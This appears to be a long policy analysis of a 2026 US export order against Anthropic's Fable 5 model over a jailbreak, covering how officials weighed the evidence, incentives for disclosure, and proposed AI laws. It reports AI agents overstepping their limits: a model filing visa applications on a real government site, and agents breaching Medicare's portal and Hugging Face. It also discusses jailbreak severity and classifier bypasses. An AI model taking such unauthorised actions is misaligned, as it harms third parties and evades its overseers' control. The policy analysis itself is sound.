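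On June 11, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. An official later told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly secure government systems. The model had identified some flaws within hours, the official said, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* does not link the test to the order. Warner's stronger version recalls the swine flu warning of 1976, which grew more certain as it moved up through the government.

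**The company's case.** Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, every leading developer would have to stop releasing models. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

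In the company's later tests, every model tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. The company produced this evidence in its own defence, but Amazon took part in the review, and others could have repeated the comparison because several of the models were on public sale.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories within two days, and the number later passed 100. The signatories argued that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

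Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on technology, had read Amazon's research. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order hasty and misguided. She argued that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defence, and that foreign models outside US export controls would match it within months.

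Goldman's test for a second expert helps to weigh these opinions. Moussouris points out that most signatories had not read Amazon's research, so a hundred signatures are weak evidence of what it showed. She had read it, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reader. The signatories are better placed to judge what defenders would lose, because many of them use such models every day, but that dependence also gives them an interest in getting the models back.

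### How the order ended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that the company had made significant progress and could offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned four days earlier, because the government could approve its users one by one.

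Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens both requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

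Moussouris was partly right about the drawbacks. Anthropic fixed the reported behaviour, but it admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

If the technique had really opened up the model's full hacking abilities, blocking it alone would have been a weak response, because similar techniques would probably have existed. The government accepted this fix in the settlement, which suggests that by June 30 it saw the problem as narrow, or at least manageable.

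### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor one unlocks only requests that the safeguards block as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the minor category.

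The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting replaces these categories with four scores.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
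| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | Anyone can find it online |

Anthropic promises to start working on countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. If the company's comparisons are right, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same.

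The scale would have helped in June by making officials ask what the bypass added to tools that attackers already had. But capability gain depends on what else is available, so the same jailbreak will score lower each month as weaker models improve, even while attacks become easier for everyone. The scale also doesn't specify the score at which a government should intervene, and the companies drafting it sell the models it will be used to assess. A ministry could use the four questions and set its own threshold.

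### How much weight the sources deserved

In April officials had a developer's warning about its own model. The developer had something to gain from publicity, but it had also given up a general release, and CAISI was reportedly testing the model within weeks. Officials did little more than pass the warning on to banks, so they did not have to fully believe it.

In June the source was Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and also develops competing ones. These mixed motives mattered less than usual because Amazon had a demonstration, and everyone soon agreed that the technique worked. The officials' mistake was more likely in how they interpreted the demonstration than in trusting Amazon.

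In the worked example, officials start by assuming a 20 percent chance that a model's safeguards fail to prevent seriously dangerous help. Nearly every model has some narrow bypass, so finding one changes that estimate little. The table uses invented rates for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If the claim is true | If it is overstated | New chance that it is true | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
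| Testers find a narrow bypass | 95% | 80% | 23% | Restrict |
| They find a narrow bypass, and weaker models can do the same | 10% | 60% | 4% | Allow |
| They find a universal jailbreak | 40% | 2% | 83% | Block |

The administration acted as though it had the evidence in the last row, but Anthropic and the outside experts describe the evidence in the middle row. Officials said the workaround opened up everything, which would support the last row if true, but no published test supports their account.

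### What officials could undo

Advice to repair software does little harm even if the warning behind it proves wrong. The April restriction on Mythos Preview was also easy to reverse, because Anthropic could widen access whenever officials agreed. But the White House resisted admitting more organisations, which shows how an informal arrangement can become hard to change without anyone issuing an order.

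The June order was also reversible, and the government did reverse it, but it had no public expiry date. According to Wingrove and Metz, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once the company had addressed their concerns. Only the officials could judge whether it had done so.

The order was written as a form of Restrict, with nationality as the test, but it became Block because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Even the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model, was affected. The officials could have found this out by asking the company how it would comply.

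### The cost of 18 days

All users of Fable 5, which Anthropic said had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, lost access to it. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers could still use every other model. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic faced new uncertainty weeks after filing confidentially to go public. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

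In return, Anthropic built a better classifier and promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. The company might have agreed to most of this without a shutdown, since it had worked with US testers before the launch.

The worked example gives a rough way to judge such a shutdown. If the 25 points that Block loses on an overstated claim represent six months off the market, an 18-day shutdown loses about 2.5 points. At a 20 percent chance that the claim is true, the shutdown is better than leaving the model on sale only if a dangerous model would do more than 10 points of damage in those 18 days. At 4 percent, the threshold is 60 points, more than half the damage the table gives for a full release.

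The June model had already been on sale for three days, and the officials may have feared that others would find the bypass. An official who thought the chance was 20 percent and expected attackers to move quickly could reasonably have chosen a shutdown, but could not easily have justified one at 4 percent.

### Whether testing could have come first

Officials did not need a test before warning banks in April, because they would have told the banks to prepare whatever the result. Testing mattered more for later decisions, such as which organisations to warn next and when to widen access.

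In June the most useful test was to give the same task to publicly available models. Anthropic had done this with at least one rival model, GPT-5.5, by the evening it received the order. Government testers with Amazon's research could probably have done it in a day, and they had reason to check Anthropic's result themselves. The order arrived on a Friday evening, so delaying it over the weekend might have left enough time for the test. Amazon's method was not public, which limited the danger of waiting, though a suspected Chinese breach of Mythos 5 would have been a separate and more urgent problem.

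That test could not show whether somebody could widen the bypass into a universal jailbreak. Experts needed much longer to find out, and the joint review lasted about two weeks. Officials therefore needed an interim measure narrower than a worldwide shutdown.

Fable 5's design already offered one. Its classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and pass blocked cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Officials could have asked Anthropic to widen that margin until the review was over. Security teams would have faced more refusals, but everyone else could have kept using the model. The fix the government accepted on June 30 was a permanent version of the same measure.

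## How a government's response affects the next disclosure

The June order lasted 18 days, but every developer that may later find something dangerous in its own model could see what happened. Economists call this a *repeated game*, in which the same parties, or others who have been watching, face the choice again. A government's response to one claim therefore affects who comes forward with the next.

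The argument that officials should care about this has four premises:

1. A developer usually finds a dangerous capability before officials do, and can keep quiet about it.
2. It compares what it expects to happen if it reports with what it expects if it does not.
3. It bases those expectations partly on how the government treated earlier disclosers.
4. The government will need later reports.

If all four hold, a government that punishes warnings will hear fewer of them. One that answers them with subsidies, prestige or rules that hurt rivals will hear more, but a smaller share will be true.

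Developers can most easily keep quiet about a model's dangers before they release it, because afterwards outsiders can find a jailbreak themselves, as Amazon did. Developers may also draw different lessons from the same case. One on good terms with ministers may think a rival's punishment says little about how it would be treated itself.

In the earlier reporting figures, 50 of 1,000 models have the capability. The ministry chooses Restrict when a developer makes a claim and Allow when it hears nothing.

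| Situation | True claims reported | False claims made | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 90% | 19% | 2,750 |
| Fear halves all reporting | 45% | 9.5% | 3,880 |
| Rewards inflate claims | 90% | 40% | 3,750 |
| Nobody reports | 0% | 0% | 5,000 |

Losing half the reports does about as much harm as doubling the false ones.

A harsh response can therefore increase total expected loss by deterring later reports. If a claim is 60 percent likely to be true, Block has an expected loss of 16 points and Restrict has 20, so Block's is 4 points lower. But each later report that Block deters adds 10 points on average, because the ministry will choose Allow where it would have chosen Restrict. Even a 50 percent chance of deterring one report would make Block the worse choice. If the claim is 80 percent likely to be true, Block's expected loss is 12 points lower, which outweighs the loss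 from deterring one report but not two.

### Omicron, emergency loans and rescues

On November 24, 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to WHO, which named it Omicron two days later. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had stopped most travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

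The Omicron case is good evidence that disclosers get punished, but poor evidence that they then stop disclosing. South African scientists announced two more Omicron subvariants, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022. But scientists publish routinely, and they did not bear most of the lost tourism. In an AI company, the managers who decide whether to report also answer for lost sales, so punishment would probably deter them more. The travel bans came from other governments, not from WHO. Likewise, a ministry that promises to treat a developer gently cannot guarantee that customers, investors or foreign governments will do the same.

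Banks provide better evidence that fear of the response can keep an institution silent. The Federal Reserve's discount window lends to sound banks against collateral, but banks avoid it because they fear that anyone who finds out will think they are failing. Economists call this *stigma*. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning similar loans. Olivier Armantier and colleagues compared the bids with the discount window's rate and estimated in 2015 that banks would pay a premium of about 0.44 percentage points to avoid the window, rising to 1.26 points after Lehman failed.

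The banks' fear was reasonable. On September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency help. The next day, depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and they kept coming until the government guaranteed their money.

Rescues can have the opposite effect through *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura (2014) compared banks that the US government approved for TARP money with banks it turned down. The approved banks then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, while looking safer on the capital ratios that regulators watched.

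That finding is about risk-taking rather than false claims, and nobody has measured either effect among AI developers. But a developer that expects full compensation for a blocked model has less reason to spend money on safeguards. The ministry that offered compensation to discourage cheating on tests should therefore pay less than the model would have earned.

### Did the June order punish a warning?

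Four days after the order, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that no AI company had done more to warn the public and none had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, suggests as one possible interpretation that the government punished Anthropic for trying to alert it, though the writer has low confidence in the post's views.

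Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

*Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes a statement defending the administration by David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and its chief executive refused. He argued that Anthropic had to patch any hole, "big or small", because it had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, asked for regulation and championed Fable 5's safeguards. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that an administration will naturally be tough on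 a company that leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to address a safety concern.

Anthropic's chief executive had also just called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, though, as Rozenshtein notes, he wanted its use to depend on third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the idea that the company had asked for the government's action. In *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, he compares that argument to telling people who complained of a cold house that they cannot object when someone burns it down.

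Michael Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three rival explanations for the order, none of which is the warning itself: the jailbreak, the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, and Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The government also lifted the order after a fix and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which counts against the view that it singled out one company.

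There is little evidence that officials set out to punish Anthropic for its warnings. But the warnings did make its position worse, because Sacks used them to argue that the company had a duty to close even a small hole. A developer that had said nothing about its model's hacking abilities would not have faced that argument. Other developers can learn from this that their warnings may be used against them, whatever officials intended. Mowshowitz thought the order gave laboratories a reason to downplay or hide what their models can do. A reader who commented on his post predicted that they would test less, because you "can't report what you don't find".

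Amazon made the June disclosure, and the government acted on it within days. The order may therefore have encouraged developers to report on their competitors and discouraged them from reporting on themselves.

Security experts also worried that American companies would stop building tools that help defenders find and repair flaws, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If they did, the capability would never be available in a form that officials or hospitals could use.

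Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its next models, which does not fit the prediction that companies would go silent. But it made that promise while trying to get its products back, and nobody outside a company would know about a test it decided not to run.

### Five remedies

Governments can make it an offence not to report a dangerous capability. Under the original figures, *compulsory reporting* could add at most the 5 missing reports per 1,000 models, and each would save 70 points, the difference between Allow and Restrict on a true claim. But developers who fear prosecution will also report doubtful cases, and each false claim loses 5 points. The gain disappears if the rate of false claims rises from 19 to about 26 percent. Where fear has already halved reporting, a law that restored the missing reports would be worthwhile unless the rate of false claims passed about 43 percent.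 Compulsory reporting is therefore most useful where voluntary reporting has failed. Companies can still avoid having anything to report by not testing their models, so governments would need to make testing compulsory too.

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people for what they report in good faith. Without one, computer security researchers who find a flaw can lose time consulting lawyers and weighing personal risk while attackers keep working, according to Lawfare. US aviation has had such a promise since the 1970s. Pilots send reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations if the pilot reported within ten days. The promise excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, so that people can't use a report to escape the consequences of recklessness.

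The promise could protect AI developers from fines and from having the report used against them in court. It could not protect them from restrictions on the model, because governments want the reports so that they can restrict dangerous models. A developer that mainly fears a delayed release would therefore gain little from it. It also would not have helped Anthropic in June, because Amazon made the report.

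*Protection for employees* makes it riskier for a company to conceal a dangerous model. Suppose fear has halved reporting, so that developers conceal 27 or 28 of the 50 dangerous models. If protected employees revealed half of those, the ministry would save about 960 points, enough to outweigh some 190 false claims. The company could respond by showing test results to fewer people, and protection does not help if nobody ran the test.

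*Penalties for false statements* should discourage inflated claims, but they can easily discourage honest ones too. In the worked example, four out of five claims are overstated. If the ministry fined every developer whose claim proved overstated, it would fine most disclosers and make others less willing to come forward. The penalty has to apply only to claims the developer knew were false, which the ministry would need evidence such as dated test records to prove. It should also cover false assurances that a model is safe. Otherwise, a developer in doubt could avoid any risk of a fine by saying its model is safe.

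Confidential channels spare honest developers the stigma of disclosure and remove publicity as a motive for disclosing. But confidential information can leak, as Northern Rock's request for emergency support from the Bank of England did in 2007. A government order against a named model also reveals the disclosure immediately.

The Federal Reserve reduced the stigma of borrowing by auctioning loans. Many banks borrowed together, and the money arrived days later, so taking part did not mark a bank as desperate. A ministry could similarly question all the leading developers on a regular schedule, so that a meeting with officials would not suggest that a developer had found something dangerous. It could also apply any restriction to every model with the same capability, whoever reported it. Reporting would then not put a developer behind its rivals, and a rival that raised a false alarm would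 risk having its own product restricted.

Officials need a standard they can apply to everyone. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a group that organises public tests of AI safeguards, argues that this standard could not be perfect resistance to jailbreaks, because no leading model would meet it. A limit on how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools would be easier to apply evenly.

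### A limit that does not depend on disclosure

A government could also choose a rule that works whatever the developer says. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask in *Robust Technology Regulation* what a regulator should do if it cannot know what a developer will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. A company develops it to some level, which could stand for the size of an AI model or how widely the company has released it. The company learns privately as it goes and may stop at any point, but it cannot undo what it has done. The regulator sets a schedule of charges in advance, based only on the level reached. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the schedule that gives the best result under the worst possible learning process.

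The solution is for the company to pay a fixed fee to take part, nothing more up to a set limit, and a prohibitive charge beyond it. The limit is the level that maximizes the combined expected gain of the company and the regulator, given what both believe at the start. The fee equals the company's expected gain at that level.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If it is beneficial, society and the company each gain 48 points per unit of development. If it is harmful, society loses 4 × level² points and the company loses 2 × level², where level is the number of units developed. Society would then do best to stop at level 6 and the company at level 12. Their combined expected gain is 48 × level − 3 × level², which is largest at level 8, so the regulator sets the limit at 8 and the fee at 128. If the regulator cared little about fee revenue, the limit would move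 down towards 6.

The proof compares a company that learns with one that learns nothing, which develops to the limit and stops. A company that learns can always ignore the information, so it will still pay the fee. If bad news makes it stop early, the regulator, who is more cautious, also prefers that it stop. If the news is good, it still stops at the limit. So the regulator is never worse off on average when the company learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that no schedule can guarantee the regulator more than it gets when the company learns nothing.

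The hard limit exists because the regulator cannot tell two kinds of good news apart. If the chance of benefit rises to two-thirds, society would want development to reach level 12, and the limit prevents worthwhile development. If the chance rises only to 55 percent, the company would go to nearly 15, while society would want about 7. A tax that rises steadily with development can fail badly in the second case. Where harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, and it may continue even when the regulator would consider that confidence too weak to justify it.

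Asking the company to report what it has learned, and varying the charges accordingly, cannot improve the guarantee. Under the limit, the company neither gains nor loses by giving a warning.

The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- **The regulator can measure the level and enforce the limit.** Officials could measure computing power if the law let them ask for it, but two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do.
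- **The company always wants to go further than the regulator.** That fits most developers, but not one that exaggerates its model's danger in the hope of slowing its rivals.
- **There is only one company.** The limit achieves much less if a foreign laboratory can pass it.
- **Neither side can tie payments to the eventual harm.** A developer that had to pay for all the damage would be more careful by itself, though no company can pay more than it owns.
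- **The regulator does not learn.** Koh and Sanguanmoo relax this in an extension, where the limit moves as the regulator becomes more or less confident about safety. It should move only with the regulator's own beliefs, so a company's assurance can raise it only as far as officials have reason to believe the assurance.

The rule also ranks policies by their worst case, as Wald's does, so it gives up some benefits whenever the news is very good.

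In the worked example, a limit on development would come too late because the model already exists, but a limit on release could still work. The ministry could let the developer supply up to a fixed number of vetted organisations without further permission, and raise the number only after its own tests or reports from hospitals had made it more confident. This is close to Restrict, but if the ministry had announced the limit beforehand for every model of that kind, the developer would have lost nothing by warning the ministry, which matters for the next disclosure.

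## Who decides, on what evidence and for how long

A release limit needs someone to receive warnings, someone to test them, and someone with the authority to raise or lower the limit. Health and banking law assign most of these jobs, but AI law at the end of 2026 assigns only a few. In the United States, most of the rest depend on voluntary arrangements that officials made in 2026.

### What the United States set up in 2026

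On June 2, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government such a model to review for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a licence or permit requirement for new models. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

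The White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4, and they agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes some of its contents, drawing on people familiar with the process and other reports. The framework covers models with private weights that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either phrase. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and even their own staff may have limited access to it during the review.

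On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the president, voluntarily committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon, whose report led to the June order, did not sign. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

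Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case came on October 9, when Anthropic told it that a model under test had submitted visa applications through the State Department's real website. The task force's leaders replied that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Their statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

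The task force adopted its charter on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The next day, three agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

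By mid-November the task force had changed its approach. It advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. This resembles the safe harbour described in the previous section, but it is only advice to agencies, and it came five weeks after a threat. A developer deciding in December whether to report could not be sure which approach would apply.

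### Who receives a claim

OpenAI discovered this year that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for the delay.

A developer in the United States has several official contacts. CAISI is industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The June order gives the central decision to the NSA. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and a vice chair of the task force, is building a separate system through which developers would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Unless these offices share the information they receive, one may have the developer's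 evidence while another has to warn the hospitals.

These channels mainly serve developers, but reports may also come from employees, customers or rivals. The most detailed proposal for them is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress. It would have CAISI set up a confidential channel for reports from developers and the public. CAISI's director would have to review every developer's report but could ignore the public's. That is understandable, since a public inbox attracts many poor reports, but an employee's warning could go unread. Requiring the director to also review reports from people with direct knowledge of a model would be a modest addition.

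If a claim concerns a model that anyone can download, the developer cannot recall the model. Partly for this reason, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law will do so from the start of 2027. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives them 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

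| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act | In force | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
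| Super Intelligence Force statement | A demand with no stated penalty | Immediately |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Same as California's |

All of these deadlines start when an incident occurs. The developer in the worked example has discovered what its model could do, but no incident has occurred, so it could probably say nothing until release without missing any of them. A jailbreak might count as an incident under the Great American AI Act draft, which lists the failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident.

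Even real incidents have fallen outside the definitions. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether the company had to report. The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, company announcements, the victims and government testers, so the reporting laws have contributed little so far.

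If lawmakers extended these rules to capability claims, a developer that discovered a dangerous capability four weeks before release could wait until 13 days before release to report it under a 15-day deadline. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have to report at least 25 days before release. The joint review of Amazon's findings in June took about two weeks, so the 15-day deadline would leave too little time even for a test of that length.

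### Who tests it

CAISI has the most experience. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, so its staff can test what a model can do as well as whether its safeguards work. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. The agreements allow testing in classified environments.

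But CAISI depends on the developers' consent. A developer that reports its own model will probably cooperate, but one reported by a rival may not. Under the June order, the government cannot insist on access either. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says that British testers work on the same voluntary basis. It also warns that companies that stay out of the American framework may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. That gives established companies more reason to take part than a small laboratory with no government business.

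The Great American AI Act draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year to fund it for three years. Government-licensed private auditors would also examine developers' safety practices. But when companies share information with CAISI for its work, the draft would bar any government from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. This protects developers well, since they could show CAISI a dangerous model without supplying evidence against themselves. Read literally, however, the ban could stop officials from restricting the model based on what they had just learned. A narrower rule could ban fines based on the information but allow temporary restrictions.

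Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department, test developers' models periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

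That condition is weaker than it sounds if developers also choose which evaluator to hire next time. If an evaluator's test is right 90 percent of the time, but the evaluator keeps quiet about half the dangerous models it finds because it wants another contract, the test's value falls from 4.2 points per claim to 0.2. That is the same drop as when developers cheat half the time. Having CAISI assign the evaluators, and charging developers a fee to cover the expense, would remove most of the temptation to keep quiet.

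The 30-day limit also restricts what testers can do. Thirty days would have been enough for June's joint review, but the 2009 bank stress test took ten weeks, and its examiners already knew the banks.

### How much proof each measure needs

Courts require more proof when the consequences are more serious. American police need *reasonable suspicion* to stop someone briefly. In ordinary civil cases, a claim must be *more likely than not* to be true. Some more serious civil cases, such as those ending a parent's rights over a child, require *clear and convincing evidence*, often put at around 75 percent probability. A ministry can set its standards in the same way, by comparing the losses from acting on a false claim with the losses from dismissing a true one.

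| Measure | Chance that the claim is true at which it becomes worthwhile | Comparable legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Advise hospitals to speed up repairs | Close to zero | None |
| Restrict | 7% | Reasonable suspicion |
| Block | 50% | More likely than not |

A detailed claim from a developer with a good record could justify Restrict without a test. The ministry would need more evidence to justify Block, such as a successful independent test or a second developer's separate finding.

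Block requires stronger evidence if it deters later disclosures. At a probability *p*, Block's expected loss is 40*p* − 20 points lower than Restrict's. In the previous section, deterring one later report added 10 points to the total loss. If every Block deters one such report, Block is better than Restrict only when 40*p* − 20 is more than 10, so *p* must be above 75 percent. This is a good argument for requiring clear and convincing evidence before blocking a model whose own developer raised the alarm.

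Setting the standard too high does much more harm for Restrict than for Block. If the law required a 75 percent probability that a claim is true for Block, a ministry that put the probability at 70 percent would have to choose Restrict, with an expected loss of 22.5 instead of 14.5. But if the law required a claim to be more likely true than not before any restriction, a ministry that put the probability at 40 percent would have to choose Allow, with an expected loss of 40 instead of 15. A law that sets one standard for all measures will therefore require too little evidence for Block or too much for Restrict.

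Anthropic's draft and the Great American AI Act draft both use the same measure of catastrophe: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Great American AI Act draft requires a risk that is "foreseeable and material". Under Anthropic's, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

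Most cases would probably depend on whether the harm is "imminent." In the worked example, attackers can do nothing until the developer releases the model, and they would then need time to plan. The harm is foreseeable, but a judge might reasonably say it is not imminent until the attacks are under way, when a Block would prevent much less. A better test would be whether serious harm could follow before officials had another chance to act.

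The Great American AI Act draft also defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is close to comparing expected losses. But like a choice between only Allow and Block, this test could overlook limited release, so auditors should also ask whether that would keep most of the benefits.

### Who decides, and how quickly

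Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models count as covered. The NSA has skilled staff and may know how close foreign laboratories are to the same capability. But it also uses such models, so it has an interest in the hacking abilities it is judging. Nolan reports that Trahan, who also co-sponsors the newer FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

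The NSA's decision leads only to a voluntary review. No arrangement made since June gives anyone clear power to stop a release, and the government had to use export controls that month because it had nothing better suited. The reporting section of the Great American AI Act draft would let the Attorney General seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and court orders to enforce its reporting rules, but not an order to withhold a dangerous model.

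Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need a judge in Washington, DC, to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic took a stronger line in June, when Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted mandatory testing and a legal power for the government to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic's June list of those risks included AI that speeds up AI development, which the October draft leaves out.

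The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team said the draft turned the company's published ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft need not be a company's ideal bill, but thinks that offering such weak terms as a starting point was a very bad sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft after the backlash from AI safety advocates.

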